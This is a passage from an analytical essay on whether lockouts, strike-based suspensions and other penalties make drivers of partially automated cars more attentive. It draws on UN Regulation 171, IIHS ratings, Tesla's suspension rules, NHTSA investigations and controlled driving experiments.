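Lockout became a subject of negotiation later in 2024. GlobalAutoRegs' list of drafting papers includes an ETSC proposal on "repeated and/or prolonged driver disengagement", dated 30 July. Six weeks later, Japan and the United Kingdom submitted a "compromise proposal for driver DCAS lockout provision". (DCAS, or driver control assistance system, is the official name for this kind of partial automation.) The second title suggests that the delegates had disagreed about how far the lockout should go, and that they saw it as a lockout and not merely a technical reset.

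The largest change came in 2026 with a "02 series" of amendments, which extends what a partially automated car may do. According to ETSC's *Briefing* (2026), a car on a motorway may combine hands-off driving with manoeuvres it starts itself, such as changing lanes to overtake. It may also start manoeuvres on urban and rural roads, as long as the driver's hands stay on the wheel. The driver remains responsible throughout. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) also lists enhanced monitoring of driver disengagement, new warning strategies and mandatory reports to the authorities about safety-critical events.

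ETSC objects that a driver looking ahead may be thinking about something else, and that people supervise badly when the machine does nearly everything. In a roundabout or at a pedestrian crossing, drivers may have almost no time to override a bad decision. After the working party endorsed the changes in January, Mütze said in ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that expecting a person to monitor a complex machine for long periods and then intervene in a split second was "a recipe for disaster".

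The objection also applies to lockouts, since a person who stares at the road while daydreaming never risks one. Mütze had earlier argued that it is unfair to hold drivers responsible for a monitoring task they are not trained for and humans do poorly. If he is right, a lockout partly punishes people for a weakness that the design exposes.

Some governments also had doubts. China's representative asked the working party whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and whether anyone had done evaluations or surveys before amending them again. Norway's representative raised a similar question and feared that the new features would bring assisted driving too close to automated driving, though he welcomed the better monitoring. The chair of the drafting group replied that each phase added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems in the previous one. The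 chair of the working party said it would welcome safety data from all delegations.

Regulators wrote the lockout rule into Regulation 171 and then let cars do more, but the rule's existence is little evidence that it makes drivers respond to the car's alerts. The new reporting duties could eventually provide better evidence if the reports record how often cars lock drivers out and what those drivers do afterwards.

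The forum adopted the 02 series in June 2026, in the same session as Regulation 185. In May the working party had approved further supplements and sent them for a vote in November, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). One of these would let cars omit hands-on requests at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) summarises it. China's expert called the new road category incompatible with the country's own classification, and Norway's asked what it would do for safety. The drafting group has paused until it receives concrete proposals.

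### Safety ratings

Regulation 171 does not apply in the United States or Canada. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American insurers' group, tries to influence carmakers there through ratings, which have no legal force. Its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) describes tests of 14 partial automation systems in five areas: driver monitoring, attention reminders, emergency procedures, driver involvement and the use of other safety features.

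To test the monitoring, engineers cover the camera lens, obscure the driver's face, look down and take their hands off the wheel. When testing hands-free systems, they also hold a phone-sized foam block. In each case, the car should prevent the automation from switching on, or give an alert if it is already running. None of the 14 systems passed every test. Ford's two systems came close, but they did not detect that the driver's hands were busy with the block.

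The requirements for attention reminders are looser than those in Regulation 171. The car should give two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, such as a sound and a message, and add a third kind or start slowing down before 20 seconds. In one test, an engineer looked away and held the block in both hands. The Lexus Teammate system gave its first alerts after 4 seconds and began an emergency slowdown after 16. Seven of the other systems had not given two kinds of alert after 15 seconds.

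Lockout is one of three emergency procedures that IIHS looks for. If the driver does not respond to alerts, the car should begin to slow within 35 seconds, send a message to the emergency services or a help centre, and keep the automation off for the rest of the drive. IIHS reasons that anyone who ignores alerts for that long is either in distress or misusing the system. The same lockout applies in both cases, and a driver who is ill loses little by it because they should not be driving anyway.

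Only General Motors' Super Cruise had all three emergency procedures. Five systems had two, five had one, and three, including both Genesis systems, had none. IIHS tested Super Cruise in the GMC Sierra and rated it only marginal overall, the same as the Nissan Ariya with its hands-free system. Lexus Teammate received the only acceptable rating, although it lacked at least one of the emergency procedures. The other 11 systems were rated poor. A system can evidently earn a better rating than its competitors without all three procedures, and having all three does not make up for weaknesses elsewhere.

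The results apply to the cars as they were at the time. The two Tesla systems, both rated poor, ran software from before a December 2023 recall. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that in each category at least one system had performed well, and that a software update might fix some of the faults. A lockout is a good candidate for such an update, because a car that can already detect an ignored warning only needs to be programmed not to switch the automation back on.

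The UN rules and the IIHS criteria are strict in different places:

| | Regulation 157 (conditional automation) | Regulation 171 (partial automation) | IIHS (partial automation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alert | When the transition demand starts | Within 5 seconds of looking away | Two kinds within 10 seconds of disengagement |
| Automatic slowing | No sooner than 10 seconds after the demand starts, except for severe faults | Within 18 seconds of looking away | Within 35 seconds of disengagement |
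| Lockout | After any minimal risk manoeuvre | After the second unavailability response, if not before | After the first emergency procedure |
| End of lockout | New engine start or run cycle | New run cycle | End of the drive |

Regulation 171 requires the car to stop sooner than IIHS does but gives the driver a second chance before the lockout. In terms of the supervisor model, IIHS adds a penalty to the first ignored sequence, which makes the penalty more certain, but it lets the sequence last almost twice as long. Neither set of tests can show which approach makes drivers more attentive, because the test drivers are engineers who ignore the car on purpose.

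Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars star ratings for safety, also assesses how well a car monitors its driver. A draft Euro NCAP protocol distinguishes direct monitoring, in which sensors observe the driver, from indirect monitoring, which relies on evidence such as steering. It also distinguishes a single long distraction from repeated short glances away from the road, which are harmless individually but gradually leave the driver less aware of what is happening. The lockouts in Regulation 171 and the IIHS criteria mainly address the long distraction. A driver who keeps looking up briefly between messages may get many alerts, but neither standard clearly requires the car to withdraw the system in response.

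## Strike systems in cars on the road

Tesla's week-long suspensions go further than these standards require. The company has suspended customers since 2021 and has changed the rules several times, so its cars are the obvious place to look for an effect of suspensions.

### Tesla's current rules

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's most advanced driving assistance, is partial automation that works on city streets and junctions as well as motorways. According to *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of Tesla's Model X owner's manual, drivers must watch a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can use it. A cabin camera then checks that their eyes are on the road and that at least one hand is free to take the wheel. If the camera cannot see the driver's hands and arms, the car periodically prompts the driver to apply slight force to the steering wheel.

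Tesla suspends the feature for a week after five strikes, which it calls "strikeouts", or after three in cars that, it says, detect hands only through the steering wheel. Strikes count against the car, so one member of a household can lose the feature because of another. Anyone who uses a device to defeat the monitoring risks a permanent ban.

A strike expires after three and a half days without another, so the timing of strikes matters more than their number. A driver who gets a strike every third day, by ignoring the warnings until the system shuts off, gets the fifth 12 days after the first and is suspended. If the strikes come every fourth day instead, each expires before the next. The system then shuts off about 90 times a year without ever suspending the driver, although the driver still has to finish each of those trips by hand. As the manual is worded, strikes also expire while the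 car is parked.

### From open-ended bans to half-week forgiveness

Tesla built its suspensions on the trip-long lockout. In October 2021, it was extending the public "beta" test of Full Self-Driving to about 1,000 owners with perfect scores for careful driving. *Tesla will kick owners out of FSD beta program after strikeouts* (John, 2021) reported that Tesla would remove owners who collected too many strikes. The limit was three at first and later five, according to Teslarati. A 2022 release note, reproduced in Not Tesla App's *Full Self-Driving (Beta) Suspension*, defined a strike much as the manual does today.

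These early bans had no fixed length. Owners had to wait until Tesla cleared everyone's strikes at once, which took from a few days to more than six months, according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla Reduces FSD Beta 'Jail' Sentence*. An update in late 2022 shortened the ban to "approximately two weeks".

The early scheme could take the feature away from drivers who rarely ignored the car's warnings. In CleanTechnica's *Tesla Full Self Driving Beta* (2022), an owner who had paid $6,000 for the feature describes losing it after he and his wife got five strikes in 206 days of heavy use, or about one every six weeks. Under the present rules they would have kept access unless the strikes had come in quick succession.

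In December 2023, as part of a recall, Tesla began suspending drivers from Autosteer as well as from the beta. The Autopian's *Tesla's 'Autopilot' Recall Fix Includes Suspending Drivers Who Abuse The System* noted at the time that nobody knew how long the new bans would last, but they turned out to last a week.

Tesla has since relaxed the scheme in two steps. In May 2024 the cabin camera became the main monitor in cars that had one, so drivers who kept their eyes on the road got far fewer requests to touch the wheel. The same update forgave one strike for every seven days without another, according to Notebookcheck's *Tesla cabin camera will watch over drivers for road attention*. In September 2025 Tesla cut that period to 3.5 days, as Tesla North's *Tesla Lowers Autopilot and FSD Strike Forgiveness Window to 3.5 Days* (2025) reported. A driver who gets a strike every fourth day would be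 suspended after 16 days under the seven-day rule but never under the 3.5-day rule.

According to TeslaMagz's *Tesla Autopilot Strike*, Tesla's reason was that some drivers were switching Full Self-Driving off to use a phone or change the music without risking a strike. Tesla considered this less safe than doing the same things with the system on.

The number of strikes also depends on how readily the car gives warnings. In December 2025 someone asked Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, whether drivers could text while using version 14.2.1 of Full Self-Driving. "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes," he replied, according to Fortune (2025), which added that safety experts consider texting while driving illegal. The manual still tells drivers not to use handheld devices. If the car doesn't warn drivers for using a phone in light traffic, they can get fewer strikes for the same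 behaviour even if the five-strike limit stays the same.

### Lockouts that end with the drive

General Motors takes a milder approach. Its Super Cruise has the lockout that IIHS looks for, which lasts only for the rest of the drive. Ford's BlueCruise lacked at least one of the three emergency procedures in the IIHS tests.

| System | Trigger | Consequence | How access returns |
|---|---|---|---|
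| Tesla with camera monitoring | Driver ignores warnings until the system shuts off | Off for the rest of the trip; suspension after five strikes | On the next trip, or after a week if suspended |
| Tesla with steering-wheel sensing only | The same | Off for the rest of the trip; suspension after three strikes | The same |
| GM Super Cruise (as IIHS tested it) | Driver ignores alerts until the car begins to slow | Message to emergency services or a help centre; off for the rest of the drive | On the next drive |

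Super Cruise's penalty resembles a single Tesla strike. Tesla also carries strikes over from one drive to the next, so even a driver who is nearly home has a reason to avoid one.

### What American investigators found

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021 because of eleven incidents involving parked emergency vehicles. Autopilot combines Autosteer with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. The investigation grew to cover 956 crashes reported up to August 2023.

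In its closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA excluded about half of these crashes because they had too little data, were another driver's fault or fell outside the inquiry for other reasons. That left 467. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In another 145, the car left a slippery road, and in 111 the driver had apparently switched off the automated steering by accident.

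Thirteen of the 211 frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact in 59 of the 109 crashes where investigators could determine when it came into view. In a partly overlapping set of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

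Yet these drivers had met Tesla's monitoring criteria at the time. This is a serious problem for any strike system, because a driver who touches the wheel at every prompt never gets a strike, however little they see of the road. A harsher penalty for ignoring prompts would not have affected these drivers, but better monitoring might have.

NHTSA concluded that Tesla was an outlier among carmakers because it combined weak driver monitoring with a system that allowed drivers to do a great deal. It also criticised Autopilot for resisting when a driver tried to adjust the car's course, and then switching Autosteer off. The other systems that NHTSA tested paused while the driver steered and then resumed automatically. Under the supervisor model, Autopilot made staying attentive more burdensome, and a carmaker can correct that without penalising anyone. NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot"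 because it suggests that the driver is not in control. In April 2026 Tesla replaced the name in the car's interface with "Self-Driving", as S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite* reports.

Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023 to settle the matter. The recall, a software update that the cars downloaded, made visual alerts more prominent, made Autosteer simpler to switch on and off, and added checks when drivers used it off the motorway or approached traffic lights. It also introduced the suspension for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged.

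NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened another the same day, a "recall query", to find out whether the remedy worked. In *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the agency cited 20 crashes of cars that already had the new software, and objected that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

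According to the BBC article *Is texting behind the wheel of a self-driving Tesla crazy?*, NHTSA was still investigating the changes to driver monitoring in about December 2025. Its newer inquiries mostly concern how the car drives. *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) describes one into possible traffic violations by Full Self-Driving, such as responding wrongly to a signal. Another covers crashes in sun glare, dust and fog, and The Republic reported that the agency raised it to a more serious stage in 2026. Neither is likely to establish whether suspensions make drivers more attentive.

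### Why crash reports cannot isolate suspension

Recorded crashes per month fell after the recall, but the drop may overstate how well the recall worked. NHTSA's three categories contained 216 crashes from the year to August 2023, or 18 a month. In the roughly four and a half months after the remedy, there were 20, or between four and five a month. That count included only the crashes NHTSA had identified when it opened the query, and some cars received the software later than others.

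Even a reliable fall in crashes would not show that suspension caused it, because the same update also introduced larger alerts, simpler controls and the threat of a ban. There is also no useful comparison group, since 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, nearly 99%, had the update by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

Comparing cars with different strike limits doesn't isolate the effect of the limit on crashes. Cars with a three-strike limit also monitor the driver differently, so a difference in crashes could come from the sensor. The beta had suspensions two years before Autosteer did, but it also drove on city streets, where the risks are different. NHTSA counted 75 beta crashes separately and did not compare their rate with Autopilot's.

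The crash counts are incomplete. Tesla mostly learns of crashes in which an airbag or a similar device deploys, and NHTSA found that airbags deployed in only 18% of police-recorded crashes in 2021. The agency also found Autopilot crashes for which Tesla's cars had sent no notification.

More recent crash reports contain even less useful information. Carmakers must tell NHTSA about certain crashes in which partial automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Tesla's monthly total rose from 135 in March 2026 to 236 in July (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). More driving with the system on could alone explain the rise. In the public reports on the four fatal July crashes, Tesla blacked out the narrative, the software version and whether the system was approved for that road.

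In one of the four, a Tesla turning left in Maryland failed to give way to a motorcycle, and three people died. According to the public record, driver assistance was on and the car was moving at 20 mph. The record does not show whether the driver had ignored a warning. It also omits the software version, so outsiders cannot tell which alert rules applied.

To isolate the effect of suspension, researchers would need each car's dates of strikes and suspensions, along with the distance it covered with and without assistance. They could then compare drivers who had just reached the limit with drivers who had just missed it, or look for a change in behaviour when Tesla shortened the forgiveness period in 2025. Tesla's cars already count strikes, so the company could run a better test by giving randomly chosen drivers different limits.

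### Defeat devices

A strike system gives drivers a reason to satisfy the sensor, which can be easier to do by fooling it than by watching the road. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that drivers have defeated Tesla's camera with sunglasses, dolls' heads and photographs of themselves. Fadilpasic (2026), in *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel*, reports that others cover the lens with paper, and that resting a hand on the wheel can satisfy the steering sensor.

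Tesla disputes part of this. According to its manual, the camera continues to monitor drivers who wear sunglasses. But when the camera became the main monitor in 2024, the car fell back on checking the steering wheel if the driver wore them.

A driver who fools the sensor may be in more danger than one who faces no penalty. The alerts that might have woken them never sound, and if they fall asleep or become ill, the car may not detect that it needs to stop. In the supervisor model, an added penalty can only increase the share of requests that people answer. On the road, it also gives drivers more reason to fake an answer, which disables these protections.

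How often this happens is unclear. NBC News found 43 videos of Tesla owners who were asleep or otherwise distracted at the wheel, 17 of them posted in 2026, and 13 citations that California police had issued to drivers. One owner who sleeps while the system drives told NBC that "as it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away". This is risk compensation, although he was describing trust in the car's driving, not in its ability to stop. The videos show that the monitoring can fail, but not how often, because people choose what to film and post. Even without strikes, drivers have a reason to fool the sensor, because doing so spares them repeated alerts.

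Tesla's own figures have the opposite weakness. Its *Article 39*, a set of safety statistics compiled to support European approval, reports that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes in North America came within seven seconds of a warning from the driver monitoring system. Tesla takes this as evidence that drivers are highly attentive. But 2.5% is still nearly 13 million lane changes, and drivers who fooled the system by propping a photograph of themselves in front of the camera would count as attentive.

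Tesla could make the monitoring harder to fool, but stricter detection also flags drivers who have done nothing wrong. Jeremy Noel Johnson, a Tesla owner and investor, recalls in Torque News' *Tesla Autopilot Being Revoked Needs a Better Solution* that his car once switched Autopilot off because it wrongly detected a device on the steering wheel. Such an error matters more when the penalty for using a device is a permanent ban.

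Police can also penalize inattentive drivers, including those who have fooled the car's camera. In November 2026 officers in Ottawa stopped a Model Y driver whose eyes were closed and whose hands were off the wheel, and the driver received a C$490 penalty. InsideEVs' *Tesla Revokes Man's Full Self-Driving For 5 Days* describes a suspended owner who complained that he was still paying $100 a month for his subscription. At that price, a week of the service costs about $23. The police penalty is much harsher, but the car monitors the driver on every trip, and research on deterrence suggests that the certainty of a penalty matters more than its severity.

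### Does suspension make driving less safe?

Johnson mainly objects that suspending Autopilot takes away a feature that prevents crashes. He cites Tesla figures in which accidents are two to three times as likely without it, and argues that Tesla should leave it on and have the police fine careless drivers instead. A fine would also waste less than a lockout, because someone receives the money. But Johnson concedes that sending every case to the police might not be feasible.

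Against this stands the IIHS position that partial automation has no demonstrated safety benefit for a suspended driver to lose.

Tesla now has more data than when either side made its case. Its customers drove nearly 2 billion miles with Full Self-Driving in 2025. They had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile, depending on the type of road, than people driving Teslas manually with active safety features. This is the right comparison for a suspended driver, who keeps those features. Tesla also reports a 71% to 90% reduction relative to cars without them.

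These figures may be a sign of a benefit, but they don't prove one. Tesla acknowledges that it could not account for traffic density, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving was. If people switch the system on in easy conditions and drive themselves in hard ones, the system will look safer than it is. Tesla describes the results as observational associations, not causal estimates.

The averages also aren't specific to suspended drivers, who have ignored repeated warnings on several trips. Partial automation depends on the driver to catch its mistakes, so the benefit for these drivers could be much smaller than average, or zero. It could also be larger, if they would look at a phone just as often while steering by hand.

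Even if Tesla's figures are entirely causal and apply to suspended drivers, a single suspension does little harm. A reduction of 40% to 69% means manual driving is about 1.7 to 3.2 times as risky as driving with the system. For someone who otherwise always uses the system, one week of manual driving a year would raise the expected number of major collisions that year by between 1% and 4%. To offset that increase, the threat of suspension would only have to make the driver's other 51 weeks about 1% to 4% safer.

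The trip-long lockout is harder to defend on these grounds, because it makes people steer by hand just after they have shown that they are not paying attention. If the cause is drowsiness, neither manual nor assisted driving is a good idea. In a September 2026 letter to the transportation secretary, Illinois congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi objected to a message that encourages drivers whom the car has identified as drowsy to "stay focused with FSD". The message presents the assistance as a remedy for tiredness, but the strike system withdraws it from drivers who are too tired to respond.

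The drivers who switched the system off to use their phones are a bigger problem for Tesla's approach than the suspended ones. They don't appear in strike counts, and on any trip they can give up the assistance when they are least attentive. If many drivers do this, the threat of suspension could cause more crashes than the suspensions themselves, but Tesla has not published how often it happens.

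## What controlled experiments show

Researchers can avoid the main weakness of crash reports by giving similar drivers the same alerts but different consequences for ignoring them. Hardly any have done this. Most have varied the alert instead, and those who tested a consequence changed other things at the same time.

### Reminders without a penalty

*Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts* (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, 2015) reports three experiments run for NHTSA on closed test tracks. One tested attention reminders in partial automation. Fifty-six people each spent three one-hour sessions driving a Cadillac with a prototype system, while an experimenter handed them cards with tasks to do on a tablet, such as sending an email. Some drivers got a reminder after looking away for 2 seconds, some after 7 seconds, and the rest got none.

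A reminder began with a visual signal. If the driver didn't look up within 5 seconds, the seat also vibrated. After another 5 seconds a sound was added, and all three signals continued until the driver took the wheel. The automation then switched off, and the driver had to switch it back on, which was a tiny consequence. The experiment compared reminders with no reminders, and every driver who got reminders faced this consequence, so it can't separate the effect of the switch-off from that of the reminders.

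Blanco and colleagues measured the share of time drivers spent looking at the road, the mirrors or the car's displays while they had a task to do. In the 2-second group, it was 35% just before a reminder and 32% just after. In the 7-second group, it rose from 17% to 28%. For drivers without reminders, it was 18% at randomly chosen moments. Late reminders thus raised attention, but frequent early ones kept it higher overall. Drivers in the 2-second group still spent about two thirds of these periods looking at something else, though the experimenters had given them the distracting tasks.

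Drivers also became slower to respond to the reminders, taking an average of 2.4 seconds in the first hour and 3.0 seconds in the second and third. Of 454 sampled reminders that ended before the sound came on, 117 had reached the seat vibration, so drivers had let about a quarter of them run for at least 5 seconds. Some drivers ignored the visual signal and waited for the seat to vibrate. As in the supervisor model, they had no reason to respond to the early stage, because nothing happened if they didn't. Another reason for the slower reactions, Blanco and colleagues suggest, is that the reminders never signaled a problem the driver had to fix.

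The experimenters secretly made the car drift out of its lane to test whether drivers were ready for a real problem. Without being told to, 53 of 54 drivers took control when the car gave an alert, compared with only 26 of 49 when it did not. Drivers who had been getting reminders reacted faster to the silent drift than drivers who had not, but the difference was statistically significant only in the first hour. The reminders got drivers to look up, but there is little sign that they made drivers more vigilant between reminders for long.

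Better alerts can help drivers regain control much faster without any penalty. In another of the three experiments, 25 drivers took an average of 4.8 seconds to regain control after a visual alert alone and 1.3 seconds when the seat also vibrated. In the supervisor model, the better alert reduces *k*, the effort of answering, and unlike an increase in *K*, this leaves the driver better off.

The remaining experiment, also with 25 people, simulated conditional automation. A gradual takeover request began with a message and a countdown, and drivers took an average of 17 seconds to regain control. An urgent request combined a red display, an instruction to take over "now" and automatic braking, and drivers responded in 2.3 seconds. The braking, the wording or both may have hurried them, but Blanco and colleagues did not test the two separately. The gradual request would also have ended in braking,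 but every driver took over long before then. They had watched a video of the whole sequence and the countdown showed how much time was left, so it was reasonable for them to finish what they were doing first.

### A trial with consequences

The most direct experimental support for penalizing drivers who don't respond to alerts comes from Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017), in *Strategies to Assist Drivers in Remaining Attentive While Under Partially Automated Driving*. They thought earlier work for NHTSA, probably the reminder experiment by Blanco and colleagues, had used too incomplete a version of the alerts, so they gave 25 drivers a prototype closer to a production design, which included consequences for failing to respond. They concluded that such consequences "substantially increase driver compliance" with the system's cues, prompts and alerts.

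The finding agrees with the supervisor model, in which a higher *K* brings more answers, but it is weak evidence on its own. The sample was small. The study introduced the consequences along with other changes to the alerts, so either could have caused any improvement over the earlier work. Green worked for General Motors, which had an interest in the design. The conclusion covers only whether to have consequences, not which kind works best or how severe they must be, and it concerns compliance with alerts rather than attention to the traffic.

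Some researchers recommend penalties only as part of a larger design. In *Addressing driver disengagement and proper system use*, Mueller, Reagan and Cicchino (2021) call for escalating reminders, countermeasures against drivers who keep ignoring them, and features that keep drivers involved before their attention lapses. They warn that adopting only some of these measures may make disengagement more dangerous. If they are right, an experiment that isolated lockout would be scientifically useful but might not predict how lockout works in a car that lacks the other measures.

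### Handing back the steering at once

A car can penalise a distracted driver by making them steer immediately. Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter tested this in *Adaptive automation* (2018), using a simple simulator with a desktop monitor, a gaming steering wheel and an eye tracker. Thirty-one people, with an average age of 26, drove for just under six minutes in each of three conditions. The simulated car kept a constant 70 km/h on a road with gentle bends and no other traffic.

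Six times per drive, participants heard a beep and had to change a CD in a player beside the wheel, which meant looking away from the road. In the manual condition, they steered throughout. In the backup condition, they steered until they had looked away for 1.5 seconds, when the automation took over. In the hand-back condition, the automation steered until they had looked away for 1.5 seconds, then switched off. In both automated conditions, steering control switched back once the participant had looked at the screen for about 4.5 seconds.

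The lane, workload and CD figures below are medians.

| | Manual | Backup | Hand-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the drive with automation on | 0% | 22% | 76% |
| Average distance from the lane centre | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| Average distance while steering by hand | 0.55 m | 0.42 m | 0.71 m |
| Largest distance from the lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Self-rated workload (0–100%) | 46.7% | 31.7% | 46.7% |
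| CD task score (out of 10) | 8.50 | 9.00 | 8.67 |
| Participants who preferred it | 8 | 22 | 1 |

The hand-back condition had the best average position because the automation steered for three quarters of the drive. The largest deviation matters more for safety. The lane was 5 metres wide, so a car 3.14 metres from the centre had left it. The largest deviation was significantly worse with hand-back than with backup. It was also worse than in manual driving, but not significantly so by the study's strict threshold.

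The figures for steering by hand make hand-back look worse than they should. In the hand-back condition, people steered mainly while changing a CD, whereas in the manual condition they steered all the time, including on easy stretches. In the backup condition, the automation took over in most of the difficult moments. Some of the gap therefore reflects when people steered rather than how the handover affected them.

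Two features of the simulator also made the handover unusually rough. The only warning was a bar on the simulated dashboard that turned yellow 0.75 seconds beforehand, and a participant looking at the CD player was likely to miss it. The steering wheel did not turn with the automation, so when the driver regained control, the car's steering jumped to match the wheel's angle. Cabrall and colleagues think this may explain some of the large deviations.

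Participants appeared to look away slightly more under the threat of having to steer than in manual driving, although the design was meant to make them look away less. But the experiment was a poor test of deterrence. Participants were told to look at the CD player, and the experimenter scored how well and how fast they changed the CD. There was no penalty for leaving the lane beyond the poor driving itself. The experiment also had no condition in which the automation kept steering whatever the driver did, so it can't show whether the hand-back reduced glances away from the road compared with automation that has no penalty.

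The backup condition provides some of the evidence for risk compensation that was missing earlier. Participants looked away more when they knew the automation would take over, and they scored higher on the CD task. They were relying on a fallback that responded to their inattention, not just on the car's general ability to drive. Their lane-keeping still improved because the simulated automation never made a mistake. With a less reliable fallback, the harm from looking away more could outweigh the benefit.

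### Why the timing of the penalty matters

Withdrawing assistance and preventing the driver from turning it back on are separate steps that can happen at different times. A car can keep steering while it escalates its alerts, and switch the automation off for the rest of the trip only after the driver is looking at the road and has taken the wheel. If the driver never responds, the car can come to a stop and then begin the lockout.

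Cabrall and colleagues' results are evidence against withdrawing assistance from a driver who is looking elsewhere. The large deviations occurred when steering returned to a driver who was holding a CD in one hand. A lockout that begins after the driver has resumed control doesn't create that situation, so the experiment gives no reason to reject it.

The two measures also differ in the supervisor model. A lockout raises *K*, which falls only on the supervisor. A sudden hand-back also raises *S*, the harm to other people, because a car that nobody is steering can hit someone else. A sudden hand-back therefore does more harm than good unless it prevents enough lapses to make up for this danger.

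Production cars do not always separate the two measures. Tesla's Autosteer hands back the steering and starts the lockout at the same time, before the driver has shown any sign of being ready. But it does so after a series of warnings rather than after 1.5 seconds, and an automatic stop follows. The experiment therefore gives more reason to worry about the moment of handover in such a sequence than about the manual driving that follows.

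A carmaker can make that manual driving safer by withdrawing only the continuous steering and leaving emergency lane-keeping on, much as Tesla leaves its active safety features on during a suspension. But the results from the backup condition suggest that drivers who know about this protection may look away more than they would without it.

### More recent experiments

Most later researchers have continued to study alerts. Atwood, Guo and Blanco studied active warnings in *Evaluate driver response to active warning system in level-2 automated vehicles* (2019). *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* (2025) concerns sounds that come from a particular direction. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) varies the timing of reminders that combine smell and sound, after 20 minutes of monotonous driving in conditional automation.

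Other researchers have tried to make reminders more engaging. NC State's *How simple prompts can make partially automated cars safer* (2025) describes two experiments in which the car beeped and displayed a question about the surroundings, such as whether the vehicle behind was following at a safe distance. In one, 24 people each completed six simulated drives. According to *driving engagement in partially automated driving*, a summary by the first author, Xiaolu Bai, the questions led to faster reactions and fewer crashes when the distraction was mild. In the other experiment, the competing task was engaging and rewarding, and the questions did not bring drivers' attention back.

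A penalty for fallbacks might help most when a driver is absorbed in a rewarding task. A question about the traffic gives a bored driver something to do, but it offers little to an absorbed one. A penalty would at least give the absorbed driver something to lose. These experiments tested only prompts, so it is unknown whether a penalty would be large enough to outweigh the task's reward.

Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, tested a system closer to current rules. In a simulator in Munich, 45 people each completed five 25-minute city drives, one or two days apart. The simulated car monitored their gaze and began its warnings after 5 seconds of looking away, as in Regulation 171, or after a total of 10 seconds within any 30-second period. If the driver did not respond, the warnings escalated until the system shut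 itself off.

Near the end of the last drive, the car failed to react to a construction barrier and gave no warning. A speed limit sign 50 metres before the barrier gave attentive drivers nearly 6 seconds to act at the expected speed. Of the 22 people for whom the system had worked perfectly until then, 19 intervened only after passing the sign. Eight of them came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, including two who hit the barrier. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that monitoring of this kind may not be enough to keep such systems safe in cities.

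The other 23 people had experienced five system limits on every drive, such as a junction the car could not handle. Each time, 4 seconds before switching off, the car asked them to take over. They reacted to the barrier significantly faster than the first group. Four came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and one of them hit the barrier. The two groups took part months apart and the researchers did not assign people to them at random, so some of the difference may come from who took part. Still, the result suggests that requests that require real action can keep people ready without a penalty.

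All 45 people faced the same shutdown if they ignored warnings, so the results cannot show whether it made anyone more attentive. Some still reacted late, which is unsurprising because a driver could avoid the shutdown by looking up for a fifth of a second after a long glance away.

No experiment appears to have isolated the effect of lockout by keeping the alerts the same and varying only whether, or for how long, drivers lose the automation. Nor does any appear to have isolated the effect of a braking pulse's force or of losing entertainment. The gap matters to regulators. In *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use*, a review for the British transport department, Carsten, Perrier and Jamson (2023) found it somewhat doubtful that UK drivers would respond appropriately to prompts, and called for more research.

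A suitable trial would not be hard to design. Researchers could give all drivers identical alerts and randomly assign whether they can switch the automation back on at once, after ten minutes, or only in the next session. They would need to explain the rule beforehand and measure how drivers behave while the automation is still available. A silent failure near the end, like the one involving the barrier in Munich, would test whether drivers in the stricter groups were watching the traffic or only answering the alerts.

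### The limits of short trials

Even that trial would miss some of what happens on the road. Cabrall and colleagues recorded less than 20 minutes of driving per person, and Blanco and colleagues' longest experiment lasted three hours. Drivers' reactions to reminders slowed within those three hours, which suggests that they were still adapting when the experiment ended. Someone who uses a system for a month has more time to learn how long each alert lasts. Researchers would also need many drives to see how people respond to a record like Tesla's strikes.

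Experiments can hardly show whether people would stop using the automation when using it is part of the task. Nkusi and colleagues told participants to keep the automation on as much as possible unless they felt uncomfortable or unsafe, but an owner can leave it off for any reason. Preferences in the CD experiment hint at how much this could matter, since only one of 31 participants liked the hand-back condition best and eight preferred to steer for the whole drive.

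Losing the automation also matters less to trial participants than to owners, because participants haven't paid for it and have no long journey ahead of them. A trial could therefore underestimate the effect of a lockout. But participants are also less tempted by distractions, because an assigned email or a CD is less compelling than a message from a friend, and that could make any penalty look more effective than it is. Participants know that a simulator cannot hurt them, and on a test track an experimenter sits beside them and tells them when to take the wheel.

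## What drivers do over weeks of use, and what they say

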